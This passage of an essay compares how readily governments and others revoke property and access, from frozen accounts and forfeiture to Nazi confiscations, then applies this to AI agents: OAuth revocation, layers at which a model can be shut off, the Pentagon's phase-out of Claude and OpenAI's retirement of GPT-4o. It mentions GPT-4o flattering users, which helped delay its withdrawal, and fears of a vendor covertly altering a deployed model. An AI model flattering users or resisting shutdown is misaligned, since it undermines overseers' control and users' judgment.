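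The government told Parliament that about 280 accounts, credit cards and other financial products, worth C$7.9 million in total, had been frozen (openparliament.ca). Of this, C$3.8 million came from a payment processor, which leaves an average of about C$15,000 for each of the others. Banks also froze some joint accounts, which affected people who had taken no part in the protest (The Canadian Press, 2022). Members of Parliament asked how those people were supposed to pay rent or child support.

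The government revoked the emergency on 23 February. According to testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, banks released accounts soon after police told them the customers had stopped taking part, although some accounts stayed frozen under separate court orders. Nobody forfeited money under the emergency order.

The courts took much longer to review the order. In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that no national emergency had justified it. He also faulted the government for not requiring that "some objective standard be satisfied" before banks froze accounts, as meadowlakeNOW reported. The government appealed and lost on 16 January 2026. In *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the Federal Court of Appeal held that the order breached the constitutional protection against unreasonable search and seizure, because banks had to disclose customers' property without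 a warrant.

JURIST's *Canada appeals court finds 2022 Emergencies Act invocation unreasonable* (2026) describes the judgment as condemning the account-freezing framework as well as the searches, but the court's own summary mentions only the searches. So it is less clear whether a government could freeze accounts without going to a judge if it had found them lawfully. According to CCLA's *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear a further appeal. The protesters had their money back within days, but more than four years later there is still no final ruling on whether the government was allowed to freeze it.

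### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

Since February 2025 the US government has sanctioned a growing number of officials at the International Criminal Court (ICC), freezing their assets in the United States and forbidding Americans from doing business with them. The court tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and other atrocities. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's claim that it can try Americans for crimes committed in member countries.

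Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge at the court, described the effects of US sanctions to members of the European Parliament. Justice Info's *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty* reports that one day after her listing, a European bank that had served her for decades announced it would close her account, and it did so within days. Her credit cards stopped working at once. Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal blocked or cancelled her accounts overnight, without warning. Banks may even reject her euro payments between European banks.

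Other officials have had similar experiences. The French judge Nicolas Guillou's online bookings are cancelled immediately, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. The chief prosecutor Karim Khan's bank accounts were closed, and Newsday reported that Microsoft cancelled his court email address. Microsoft has said it never stopped serving the court itself.

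US sanctions do not directly bind a European bank that handles euros in Europe. It complies anyway because it fears losing its American business or becoming the next target. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations expert on the independence of judges, says that many people would call this "over-enforcement". The US government therefore did not need to order Hohler's bank to act, and Hohler had no order from a European authority to challenge. Some of what she lost, such as her Apple account, was only permission to use a service. Her bank balance was her property, and the bank still owed it to her, but money is hard to use without an account to receive it.

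The remedies have mostly gone to Americans. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan permanently barred the government from applying the sanctions to two law professors who work with the International Criminal Court, because this would violate their freedom of speech, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *U.S. Court Bars Enforcement of Sanctions that Undermine the Rule of Law* (2026). In October 2026 Furman gave the same protection to two American human rights groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

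Three ICC judges sued the Trump administration in June 2026 over its sanctions against them (Reuters, *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions*, 2026). They argue that there is no national emergency of the kind the sanctions law requires, and that the decisions to list them were arbitrary (Prost, Bossa and Alapini-Gansou, *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Prost and Bossa, but not Alapini-Gansou, also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which foreigners abroad can generally invoke only if they have property or other substantial ties in the United States.

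The lawsuits have not made the US government more cautious. In August it sanctioned the court's president, Tomoko Akane (AFP, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*, 2026). On 9 October it sanctioned the whole court, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) describes a six-month ultimatum to the court and its supporters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that either the ICC would end its threats "or we will end the ICC" (quoted in EJIL: Talk!, *The US Sanctions Against the ICC*, 2026).

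### Civil forfeiture in the United States

In civil forfeiture, an American government takes title to property that it connects with a crime. The case is against the property itself, so the government does not have to convict or even charge the owner. A federal agency that seizes cash must normally send the owner notice within 60 days. The owner then has at least 35 days after the notice is mailed to file a claim. If nobody files one, the agency keeps the money without a judge reviewing the case. If the owner does file, the government has 90 days to sue or return the money, and in court it must show that the money was more likely than not linked to a crime.

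*Policing for Profit* (2020), a report by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against civil forfeiture, found that the federal government and the states with usable records had taken at least $68.8 billion through forfeiture since 2000. The total includes criminal forfeitures and a few very large fraud cases, so it overstates what governments took from people they never convicted. But about 84 per cent of the Justice Department's forfeitures were civil, and agencies completed more than 90 per cent of those without a judge.

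Few owners get back cash that police seize. *Stop and Seize* (*The Washington Post*, 2014) examined almost 62,000 cash seizures that police had made since 2001 without a warrant or indictment. Owners challenged only about a sixth of them, and the government agreed to return money in 41 per cent of those cases, often after more than a year. Owners therefore recovered something in about 7 per cent of all the seizures. Some of the rest were no doubt drug money that nobody dared to claim. But innocent owners are also discouraged from making a claim because a lawyer can cost more than the cash seized. In the states with data, half of all cash forfeitures were below about $1,300, while the Institute for Justice estimates that a lawyer costs around $3,000 for even a simple case.

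In 2019, Alabama police seized Halima Culley's car after arresting her son, who was driving it, for possessing marijuana. She got it back after 20 months. In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution entitles such owners to a timely forfeiture hearing, but not to an earlier hearing on whether police may keep the car in the meantime.

Houses are safer, because federal agencies must go to court to forfeit land or buildings. In *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the government must normally give an owner notice and a hearing before seizing her house, partly because a house cannot be moved out of reach while the court decides.

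### A bank levy and a gold order

Governments have sometimes taken money from a whole class of holders at once. On Saturday 16 March 2013, euro-area finance ministers agreed to rescue Cyprus on condition that it tax every bank deposit in the country. The rate would be 6.75 per cent up to €100,000, the limit of deposit insurance, and 9.9 per cent above it. The banks stayed shut so that nobody could withdraw money first.

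Cyprus's parliament rejected the plan three days later with no votes in favour. Under the deal that replaced it, people with less than €100,000 lost nothing, and larger depositors in the two biggest banks lost far more than 9.9 per cent. The Bank of Cyprus turned 47.5 per cent of its depositors' uninsured money into shares in the bank at €1 each, and sold new shares the next year at €0.24. Depositors at the other bank, Laiki, lost almost everything above €100,000. The EU's courts rejected depositors' claims for damages. The government also limited withdrawals and transfers to prevent a run, and these limits lasted in some form until 2015.

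Small depositors were spared because there were many of them and they could vote, while many of the large depositors were foreigners who could not. Large depositors also could not withdraw their money in time, because the banks were closed before most of them knew it was in danger.

The American gold order of 1933 was slower and relied on owners to comply. On 5 April President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to hand in gold coins, bars and certificates by 1 May. They could keep up to $100 in coins, as well as jewellery and rare coins. Anyone who disobeyed risked ten years in prison. The Federal Reserve paid the official price of $20.67 an ounce in paper money, and in January 1934 the government raised the price to $35. Owners who had complied had therefore received 59 per cent of the new price.

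Many people did not comply. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), discuss official figures that showed about $287 million of gold coin still in private hands in January 1934, roughly half as much as in February 1933. Some of it had been lost or exported, but people had probably hidden much of the rest. Investors who sued did no better than those who obeyed. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court found that Congress had no power to cancel the government's promise to repay its bonds in gold, but it also held that the bondholder had proved no loss and awarded him nothing. Americans could not freely own gold again until December 31, 1974.

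### Foreign investors and what they collect

Foreign companies have few votes and can be popular targets, so they are a good test of how often governments expropriate when they can. Stephen Kobrin (1980) found that 76 developing countries took over 1,535 foreign firms in 511 acts between 1960 and 1976, less than 5 per cent of the foreign firms in those countries. The number of acts peaked at 83 in 1975 and fell to almost none by the late 1980s.

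Takings declined partly for reasons unrelated to respect for foreign property. Many governments had already taken the mines and oil fields they wanted, and after the debt crisis of the 1980s they needed new investment. They had also learned to collect more through taxes and regulation, which these counts don't include. When oil and mineral prices rose in the 2000s, Venezuela and Bolivia began taking over foreign firms again.

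Investors can often take a government to international arbitration under a treaty. According to the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, investors won money in about 28 per cent of the cases concluded by the end of 2023, and states won about 37 per cent. Most of the others were settled or dropped. Successful investors received, on average, about two-fifths of what they claimed. These cases cover every kind of treaty breach, not only expropriation.

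Owners who win an award may also struggle to collect it. Russia broke up the oil company Yukos between 2003 and 2007 through tax bills and forced sales. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded Yukos's main shareholders about $50 billion. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but Russia refuses to pay, so the shareholders have to look for Russian state property in countries whose courts will let them seize it. Argentina, by contrast, took 51 per cent of the oil company YPF from the Spanish firm Repsol in 2012 and gave Repsol $5 billion in bonds two years later, about half of what Repsol had demanded. At the time, Argentina wanted foreign partners for its shale fields, and Repsol was threatening to sue any company that took part. No complete public record shows how much of the money tribunals award is ever paid.

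### How little states recover from criminals

In all these cases, the government could find the property. Governments have much less success with property they cannot find. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in *Does Crime Still Pay?* (2016) that authorities in the EU froze or seized 2.2 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014, and finally confiscated 1.1 per cent. Its report *The Other Side of the Coin* (2023) still put recoveries below 2 per cent. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) thought that less than 1 per cent of illicit money worldwide was seized, and perhaps only 0.2 per cent.

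These percentages are rough, because nobody can measure hidden income precisely and criminals spend part of it before the police look for it. But the true figure would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion. Criminals have no good title to the money, public opinion is against them, and the state has every legal power it needs to take it. They keep it anyway, because they have moved it through companies, relatives and foreign accounts until nobody can connect it with them. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until 23 November 2026 to widen their powers of confiscation, so there are no results yet.

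This is the best evidence that not all wealth is easy to revoke, but it hardly applies to an honest owner. The woman's house, account and shares are in her name, so a government can find everything she has in an afternoon, using the same records she would use to prove ownership in court.

### Takings aimed at a group

The figures so far are averages, which may not show that a small number of people are in great danger. Suppose 99 per cent of a country's owners face a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of losing a holding without compensation, while the other 1 per cent belong to a group the government has turned against and face a 50 per cent chance. The average risk is about 1 per cent. If a holding yields 100 a year and the discount rate is 5 per cent, it is worth about 1,670 at the average risk, but 1,818 to most owners and 182 to members of the group.

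Jews in Nazi Germany were such a group. About half a million lived there in 1933, less than 1 per cent of the population. In *Robbing the Jews* (2008), the historian Martin Dean describes how, for most of the 1930s, the state took their property in stages and through ordinary institutions such as tax offices, banks and notaries.

The Nazi government's first tool for taking Jewish emigrants' property was a law passed in 1931, before it came to power. To keep capital in Germany, the law taxed wealthy people who left the country at 25 per cent of their property. In 1934 the government lowered the threshold from 200,000 Reichsmarks to 50,000, so that many more Jewish emigrants had to pay. What they had left went into blocked accounts. They still legally owned this money, but they could exchange it for foreign currency only at a punitive rate, and by September 1939 they lost 96 per cent of it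 in the exchange.

In April 1938 the German government ordered Jews with property worth more than 5,000 Reichsmarks to register all of it. In November, after mobs organised by the Nazi Party had burned synagogues and wrecked Jewish shops, the government fined the victims one billion Reichsmarks. Tax offices collected the fine as 20 per cent, later 25 per cent, of each person's registered property. The state also confiscated the insurance payments for the damage. A decree of 3 December let officials order Jews to sell their businesses and land. It also gave Jews a week to deposit their shares and bonds at a bank, where they could not sell them without permission.

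In the last step, a decree of 25 November 1941 stripped Jews living abroad of German citizenship and transferred their property to the state, with no decision needed about any individual. The decree also applied to people whom the government itself deported across the border. As the trains left for the ghettos and killing sites in the east, tax officials sold the contents of the empty flats, often at public auctions.

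German Jews could not defend their property through elections or the courts, because they had lost the vote in 1935 and judges applied the decrees against them. Other homeowners did not see the seizures as a threat to themselves, and many bought the property cheaply. Hume's convention of respecting property does not protect people too weak to retaliate, and the German majority could exclude a minority from the convention without weakening their own protection.

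After the war, an American military law of 1947 and later West German laws returned some of the property or paid for it. Claims in East Germany had to wait until 1990, by which time most of the owners were dead. Many families had no heirs because the Nazis had killed every member.

Idi Amin took the property of Uganda's Asians much more quickly. In August 1972 he gave them 90 days to leave. About 50,000 went, with little more than they could carry, and Amin handed their shops, factories and farms to soldiers and supporters. Asians had run much of Uganda's trade and industry, and output collapsed after they left. Their skill did not protect them, although by Rajan and Zingales's argument it should have made them among the safest owners in Africa. Amin wanted to reward his followers at once, and he did not have to bear the later loss himself. Ugandan governments began returning property in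 the 1980s and invited the owners back.

### The grandchildren of Chinese landowners

Communist China took property from a whole class and then tried to stop that class from recovering. In the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, the Communists took more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland from landlords and rich peasants and gave it to poorer peasants. Officials and crowds killed very large numbers of landlords. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, the government closed universities and held back the children of landlords because of their family background.

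In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), the economists Alberto Alesina, Marlon Seror and colleagues combined archival records with modern censuses and surveys to see what became of these families. The revolutions left the children of the old elite with no lasting advantage over other people of their generation. But the grandchildren earn 16 per cent more than people whose grandparents were not part of the elite, and have about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

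The families did not get their land back, so they must have kept something else. Alesina and colleagues find evidence that parents passed on skills and values, and the grandchildren are more likely than others to favour education and to think that hard work leads to success. They also find evidence that family networks survived, so relatives could help each other once the economy opened up.

The study covers only families that survived and stayed in China, so it leaves out those who suffered most, and an earnings advantage of 16 per cent is small compared with a lost estate. Still, it supports Hume's view that possessions are more exposed than advantages of mind and body, since another government could transfer the woman's house to someone else but not her education.

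### Which holdings were easiest to revoke

| Case | Who acted | Time to take effect | Cost to those who acted | Owner's remedy | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's reserves, 2022 | EU and other G7 governments | Four days | Russian seizures of Western companies | Lawsuits, without success so far | No, but title has not moved |
| Canadian protesters, 2022 | Police and banks | About a day | Defeat in two courts | Ruling in 2026, under appeal | Yes, within days for most |
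| ICC officials, 2025–26 | US government, then banks abroad | A day to a few days | Little so far | Lawsuits, won only by Americans | No |
| US cash forfeiture | Police and federal agencies | Minutes | Very little, since agencies keep proceeds | Claim within weeks | In about 7% of one large set of seizures |
| Cyprus deposits, 2013 | Euro-area governments | A weekend, then nine days | Two years of controls on money | Shares worth much less | No |
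| US gold, 1933 | President and Congress | 26 days | Widespread evasion | Payment at the old price | No, but ownership legal from 1974 |
| Yukos, 2003–07 | Russian tax officials and courts | About four years | Award of $50 billion, unpaid | Arbitration | No |
| Jewish property in Germany | Government, tax offices and banks | Eight years, in stages | Very little from the taking itself | None at the time | Partly, after 1945 |

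Money and securities held through an intermediary were the easiest to revoke. A government or a cautious bank could stop an owner from using them within days, without a judge and often without notice. That is nearly as fast as the woman cancelling her AI agent's credential. Wealth gave little protection, since Russia's central bank lost access to €260 billion about as fast as a truck driver lost access to C$15,000.

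Title to the same assets was harder to revoke. Canada never took it from the protesters, and the EU has not taken it from Russia in almost five years of war. Keeping title helped owners most when the government was willing to restore their access, as it was with the Canadian protesters, who got their money back in full. It has helped Russia much less, since Russia can neither spend its reserves nor collect the income from them.

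A small holding can be less safe than a large one, as with cash seized by American police. The owner has good legal arguments, but making them would cost her more than the amount seized, so the agency usually keeps the money without having to answer them.

Houses and land take longer to seize from individuals, because courts usually hear the owner first and the owner stays in possession in the meantime. This did not protect German Jews, Ugandan Asians or Chinese landlords, even though their property was no weaker in legal form than their neighbours'. They lost it because officials, judges and other owners stopped counting them among the people whose property had to be respected.

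Gold coins hidden in a drawer and criminal money hidden in a chain of foreign companies were the hardest assets for a government to reach. But a person who hides an asset cannot easily borrow against it, sell it openly or ask a court to protect it from thieves.

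## How easily an AI system's access is withdrawn in practice

The woman in the example can withdraw her AI agent's access to her $20,000 without going to a judge or giving a reason. How soon the agent stops depends on how the bank's computers check the agent's permission and how much she relies on the agent. In 2026 the US Department of Defense took about seven months to stop using one company's AI models, although nobody disputed that it could choose its own suppliers.

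### How an agent gets in

The crudest way to let a program into an account is to give it the password. The program can then do whatever the owner can. To shut it out she must change the password, which also shuts out every other program that uses it. OAuth, a family of internet standards that most large online services follow, replaces the password with a token, a string of characters that stands for a limited permission. The core standard is *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (2012), edited by Dick Hardt. If the woman's bank follows it, her agent gets access in these steps:

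1. The agent's software sends her to the bank's login page and lists the permissions it wants, such as seeing the balance and making payments. This list is the scope.
2. She logs in on the bank's own page, so the agent never sees her password, and approves the request.
3. The bank's authorisation server, the computer that issues permissions, gives the agent two tokens. The access token opens the account for a short time, such as an hour. The refresh token lasts longer, and the agent uses it to get a new access token when the old one expires.
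4. The agent presents the access token with every request. The bank's computer checks that the token is genuine and current and that its scope covers the request.
5. When she wants to end the arrangement, she removes the agent in the bank's settings, or the agent's software asks the bank to cancel the tokens.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets the rules for the request that the software makes in the last step, for example when a user uninstalls it. The woman does not need the software's cooperation, because she can cancel the permission directly with the bank. The standard requires every service that follows it to be able to cancel refresh tokens, and recommends the same for access tokens.

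Cancellation takes effect immediately in principle, but in practice it may reach some of the bank's computers later than others. The design of the access token can cause a longer delay. Some tokens are only reference numbers, which the bank's computer must look up with the authorisation server each time, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained. They hold the details of the permission themselves, and the bank's computer accepts them without checking with the server. Unless the bank builds an extra link between its computer and the authorisation server, a cancelled self-contained token works until it expires.

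If the woman cancels at a random moment, a self-contained token that lasts an hour has 30 minutes left on average, which is long enough for 1,800 payments at one a second. A five-minute token would have two and a half minutes left on average, but the agent would have to renew it twelve times as often. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave this choice to each service because faster cancellation requires more communication between its computers.

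### Permission to trade up to $50,000

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose a stricter check for agents that trade on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement. In their example, Alice lets her trading bot make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. A program on the blockchain controls the wallet that holds the money. It carries out a trade only if Alice owns the bot, she has permitted that kind of trade and not revoked the permission, and the trade falls within the 30 days. The permission then expires automatically.

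If Alice wants to stop the bot sooner, her revocation may have to become final before a pending trade goes through. The blockchain adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a revocation becomes final after about 20 blocks, or four minutes. The design therefore makes every trade above $10,000 wait for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes, which gives Alice a little under nine minutes after the bot submits a trade to revoke its permission. On day 15 of the example, the bot is responding unusually slowly, which might mean that someone has tampered with its model. Alice revokes its permission one minute after it has submitted a $50,000 trade. Her revocation becomes final 25 blocks into the wait, so the program refuses the trade when the wait ends. If she had acted at block 50, the revocation would have become final at block 70, six blocks too late.

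The numbers are illustrative, and the design has drawbacks. It delays every trade above $10,000 by 13 minutes, including honest ones. Smaller trades are not delayed, so some could go through before a revocation is final. Ramil and colleagues also let services reuse a recent check for a short time, because consulting the ledger at every step would be too slow for a fast trader. Alice still relies on other people, since the guarantee holds only while fewer than a third of the computers that keep the ledger are faulty or run dishonestly.

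### The layers of access

Cancelling a token ends one permission, but the agent may have others, and the model behind it keeps running. Someone can end an AI system's access at five or more layers. The times in the table are rough.

| Layer | Who can end it | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential | The account holder or the service | Seconds, or until a self-contained token expires | The agent and its other credentials |
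| The account | The account holder, bank or platform | Minutes to days | The owner's claim to any money in it |
| A vendor's service | The company that offers the model | Minutes, though customers usually get weeks or months of notice | The stored model and copies that run elsewhere |
| A deployment | Whoever runs that copy of the model | Minutes to switch off, months to replace if other systems depend on it | Other deployments |
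| The stored model | Everyone who has a copy | Minutes for each copy | Any copy that somebody else keeps |

A platform can block an AI system's access to a user's account against the user's wishes, as Amazon tried to do with Perplexity's shopping agent. Zhang and Xu propose a protected right to delegate, which would limit this power.

A company can return a retired model to service for as long as it keeps the model's weights, the very large set of numbers in which the model is stored. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Some companies, including Meta, have published the weights of their models for anyone to download. They cannot take those models back, because they do not know who has copies.

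Ending access at one layer can leave it intact at another. If a vendor replaces the model behind the woman's agent with a newer one, her bank will still accept the agent's token, so the new model inherits the old one's access, perhaps without her noticing.

### Credentials that nobody cancels

The revocation standard was meant partly to clear away abandoned tokens, which still work after the user has forgotten them. Most measurements of how many old credentials still work come from companies that sell products for finding them. One of these, GitGuardian, searches public code on GitHub for keys and passwords that programmers have published by mistake, and tests whether they work. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2025*, 70 per cent of the working credentials it had found in 2022 still worked. At that rate, owners cancel about one in eight each year. Truffle Security, which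 sells similar software, reported in 2025 that it had found almost 12,000 working credentials in an archive of 2.67 billion web pages.

Both companies benefit if customers think the problem is large. Their samples consist of leaked credentials whose owners often didn't know about the leak, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly people cancel a credential once they want to.

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could reveal a website's private keys. Website operators needed to revoke the certificates that vouched for those keys. Liang Zhang, David Choffnes and colleagues (2014) found that, three weeks later, operators had still not revoked about 87 per cent of the vulnerable certificates. The flaw was in the news, so many of these operators presumably knew they had certificates to revoke.

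None of the three studies measured AI agents' credentials. But these have the same weakness: somebody has to remember that they exist and take the trouble to cancel them. An expiry date avoids the problem, because the permission then ends even if everyone forgets about it.

### The order to stop using Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but would not allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.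 On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either bar it as a "supply chain risk" or compel it under the Defense Production Act to supply Claude without restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency on 27 February to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months, and that no military contractor could do business with the company during that time. A memorandum of 5 March gave the department's offices 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

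Many civilian agencies cut off access to Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Claude on a shared AI platform on the day of the order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, the Department of Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The steps were often simple. The Department of Homeland Security used firewalls to block its staff from Anthropic's tools, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had Claude removed from a website.

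The Pentagon took much longer. It used Claude to analyse intelligence through a system called Maven, and had to move that work to other models, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). On 11 September, ten days after the deadline, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department was still moving its classified work. The BBC reported on 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

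The Korean news site iNews24 put the delay at about two months and attributed it to Claude's presence in several systems. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put it at more than a month and said nobody had explained it. The second figure is closer, since 5 October is 34 days after the deadline. iNews24's explanation is plausible, because the agencies that could simply block a website or remove Claude from a menu finished much sooner.

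Parts of the government also started using a newer Anthropic model during the phase-out. In April, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in the court's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it.

### Who could switch Claude off

The Pentagon defended its decision partly by saying it feared Anthropic might revoke the military's access to Claude. A memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, warned that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If that had happened, soldiers would have lost a tool they relied on because a supplier objected to its use.

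Anthropic answered with evidence that the government did not rebut. Once it has supplied the model to the department or a contractor, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the copy in use or see what the department's staff ask. To change the model, it has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The two restrictions that Anthropic insisted on were only contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. So the user, rather than the vendor, controlled the deployment on the Pentagon's systems. The woman's agent, by contrast, runs on its vendor's service, so the vendor can switch it off.

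Two courts have reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it the hearing the Fifth Amendment requires. She also found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under a 2010 law on supply chain risks, which does not let him forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with a company.

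Anthropic brought its other case in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., under a different statute, passed in 2018. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the government's decision while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon, allowing the removal to continue. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On the evidence in the California case, Anthropic could manipulate the design only of a model it had not yet delivered.

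On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was pending in November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

The Pentagon can still decline to use Claude even if Anthropic wins both cases. Lin, who condemned almost everything else the government had done, wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She protected the company's freedom to speak, its reputation and its business with other customers.

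### GPT-4o and its users

GPT-4o was the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT for over a year. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day without warning. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. Many ChatGPT users objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had grown attached to its warmer manner and wrote about losing it as they might about losing a friend.

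The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have the model back, and within a week it had returned to their menus. Free users did not get it back. Altman promised plenty of notice before any later withdrawal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again. This time OpenAI kept to its date, withdrawing the model for good 190 days after it first did so.

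OpenAI had shown in August that it could remove the model in a day. It reversed the decision because subscribers were angry and could take their money elsewhere. Six months later, most subscribers had moved to newer models, so removing the model put much less of the company's revenue at risk.

### Where the delays came from

People at the Pentagon had connected Claude to systems that others used every day, and they needed a replacement before they could remove it. There is no sign that Claude did anything to keep its place. Anthropic did not delay the removal either, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

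In GPT-4o's case, the model itself contributed more to the delay. OpenAI had trained it partly on what users liked, and in April 2025 had withdrawn an update that made it flatter them too much. Its manner was one reason people wanted to keep it. The model could have had this effect without any aim of surviving, and OpenAI's managers still decided when to retire it.

Removing an AI system immediately makes sense only if the expected daily harm from leaving it in place is greater than the daily loss from doing without it until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon kept Claude in some of its systems for seven months after calling its maker a threat to national security. Either officials thought the loss from removing Claude from those systems would be very large, or they did not believe the harm from keeping it was as large as they said. Lin favoured the second explanation. She noted that, the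 day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

An AI system's position is as weak as it could be in terms of who can revoke its access and for what reason. Neither Claude nor GPT-4o had any say, and the notice people received was meant to help them, not the models. A single decision ended Claude's use across a dozen agencies at once, and another removed GPT-4o from all of ChatGPT. But how difficult and how fast revocation was depended on how many people relied on the system and how soon they could find another. As with the Knights Templar, usefulness protected Claude's place at the Pentagon only until the department could use substitutes, in this case models from companies such as Google and OpenAI.

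Canadian banks froze a truck driver's savings much faster than the Pentagon ended Claude's use of its intelligence data, because freezing his account didn't stop anyone else's work. But the driver still owned the money, whereas Claude never had a claim to the data.

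## Whether an AI system's access could become property

No matter how long the Pentagon had kept using Claude, the model would not have gained a claim to the data. Some people who began with only a superior's permission ended up with property that their children could inherit. Others managed large sums with little interference but never gained such property. Comparing the two groups helps show what would have to change before an AI system's access to money or computers could become property.

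### The Roman peculium

A slave could own nothing under Roman law, but masters often let trusted slaves manage a fund called a *peculium*. *Freedom and Slavery in Roman Law* lists livestock, money, houses, fields and other slaves as things the fund might contain. The master remained the legal owner and could take the fund back at any time, but in daily business people treated it as separate from the rest of his property.

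Suppose a master gives a slave 1,000 sesterces to run a bakery, and the slave buys flour on credit. *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence* (Heine and Quintavalla, 2023) explains that under the early law, if the slave didn't pay the miller, the miller had no claim against the master. Outsiders were therefore reluctant to deal with other people's slaves. The praetors, the magistrates in charge of litigation, gradually created six remedies. Three made the master liable without limit for business he had authorised, such as running a ship or a shop. The other three limited his liability, and the best known let the miller sue him up to the value of the *peculium*.

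If the bakery's fund was worth 1,000 and the slave owed 300 to the master and 900 to millers, the master could deduct his 300 first, leaving 700 for the millers. If the master knew that the slave was trading with the fund, another remedy made him share it with the other creditors in proportion to what each was owed, so the millers got 750 and he got 250. If he had emptied the fund to cheat the millers, a court could count what he had taken as still in it. These rules protected the millers against the master but gave the slave no claim.

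Masters had practical reasons to leave the fund alone. Aubert's *Productive Investments in Agriculture* describes upper-class Romans who worked through tenants and agents, free or slave, to stay out of the business of production. A slave who expected to lose every surplus would have had little reason to earn one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slave has saved 600 and brings in 100 a year more for his master than a closely supervised slave would. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that extra income is worth 2,000. A master who seized the savings would gain 600 but lose the 2,000 if the slave stopped trying. This restraint protected only slaves with valuable skills. Many slaves had no fund at all, and masters could also use violence to make people work.

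A slave with enough savings could buy his freedom from a willing master. Legally, the money already belonged to the master. Kincl (1973), in *Servus suis nummis emptus*, argues that these purchases probably began under the Republic, took place outside the law at first, and depended on the master's consent. A slave could also give an outsider the money to buy him and then free him. In the second century AD, the emperors Marcus Aurelius and Lucius Verus let the slave go to court if the buyer broke his word. The price could be high. An inscription at Assisi records that a doctor, Publius Decimius Eros Merula, paid 50,000 sesterces for his freedom.

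The doctor could own property afterwards because he was no longer a slave. Under Roman law, a slave never came to own his *peculium*, however long he had managed it.

Roman law did turn this kind of access into property for some sons. A Roman father legally owned whatever his children acquired, even as adults, and he could let a son manage a *peculium* on terms similar to a slave's. Augustus allowed sons who served as soldiers to leave their military earnings by will, and jurists later treated such a son as the owner of those earnings in nearly every respect. Emperors depended on soldiers' loyalty, but they had no comparable reason to let slaves own what they managed.

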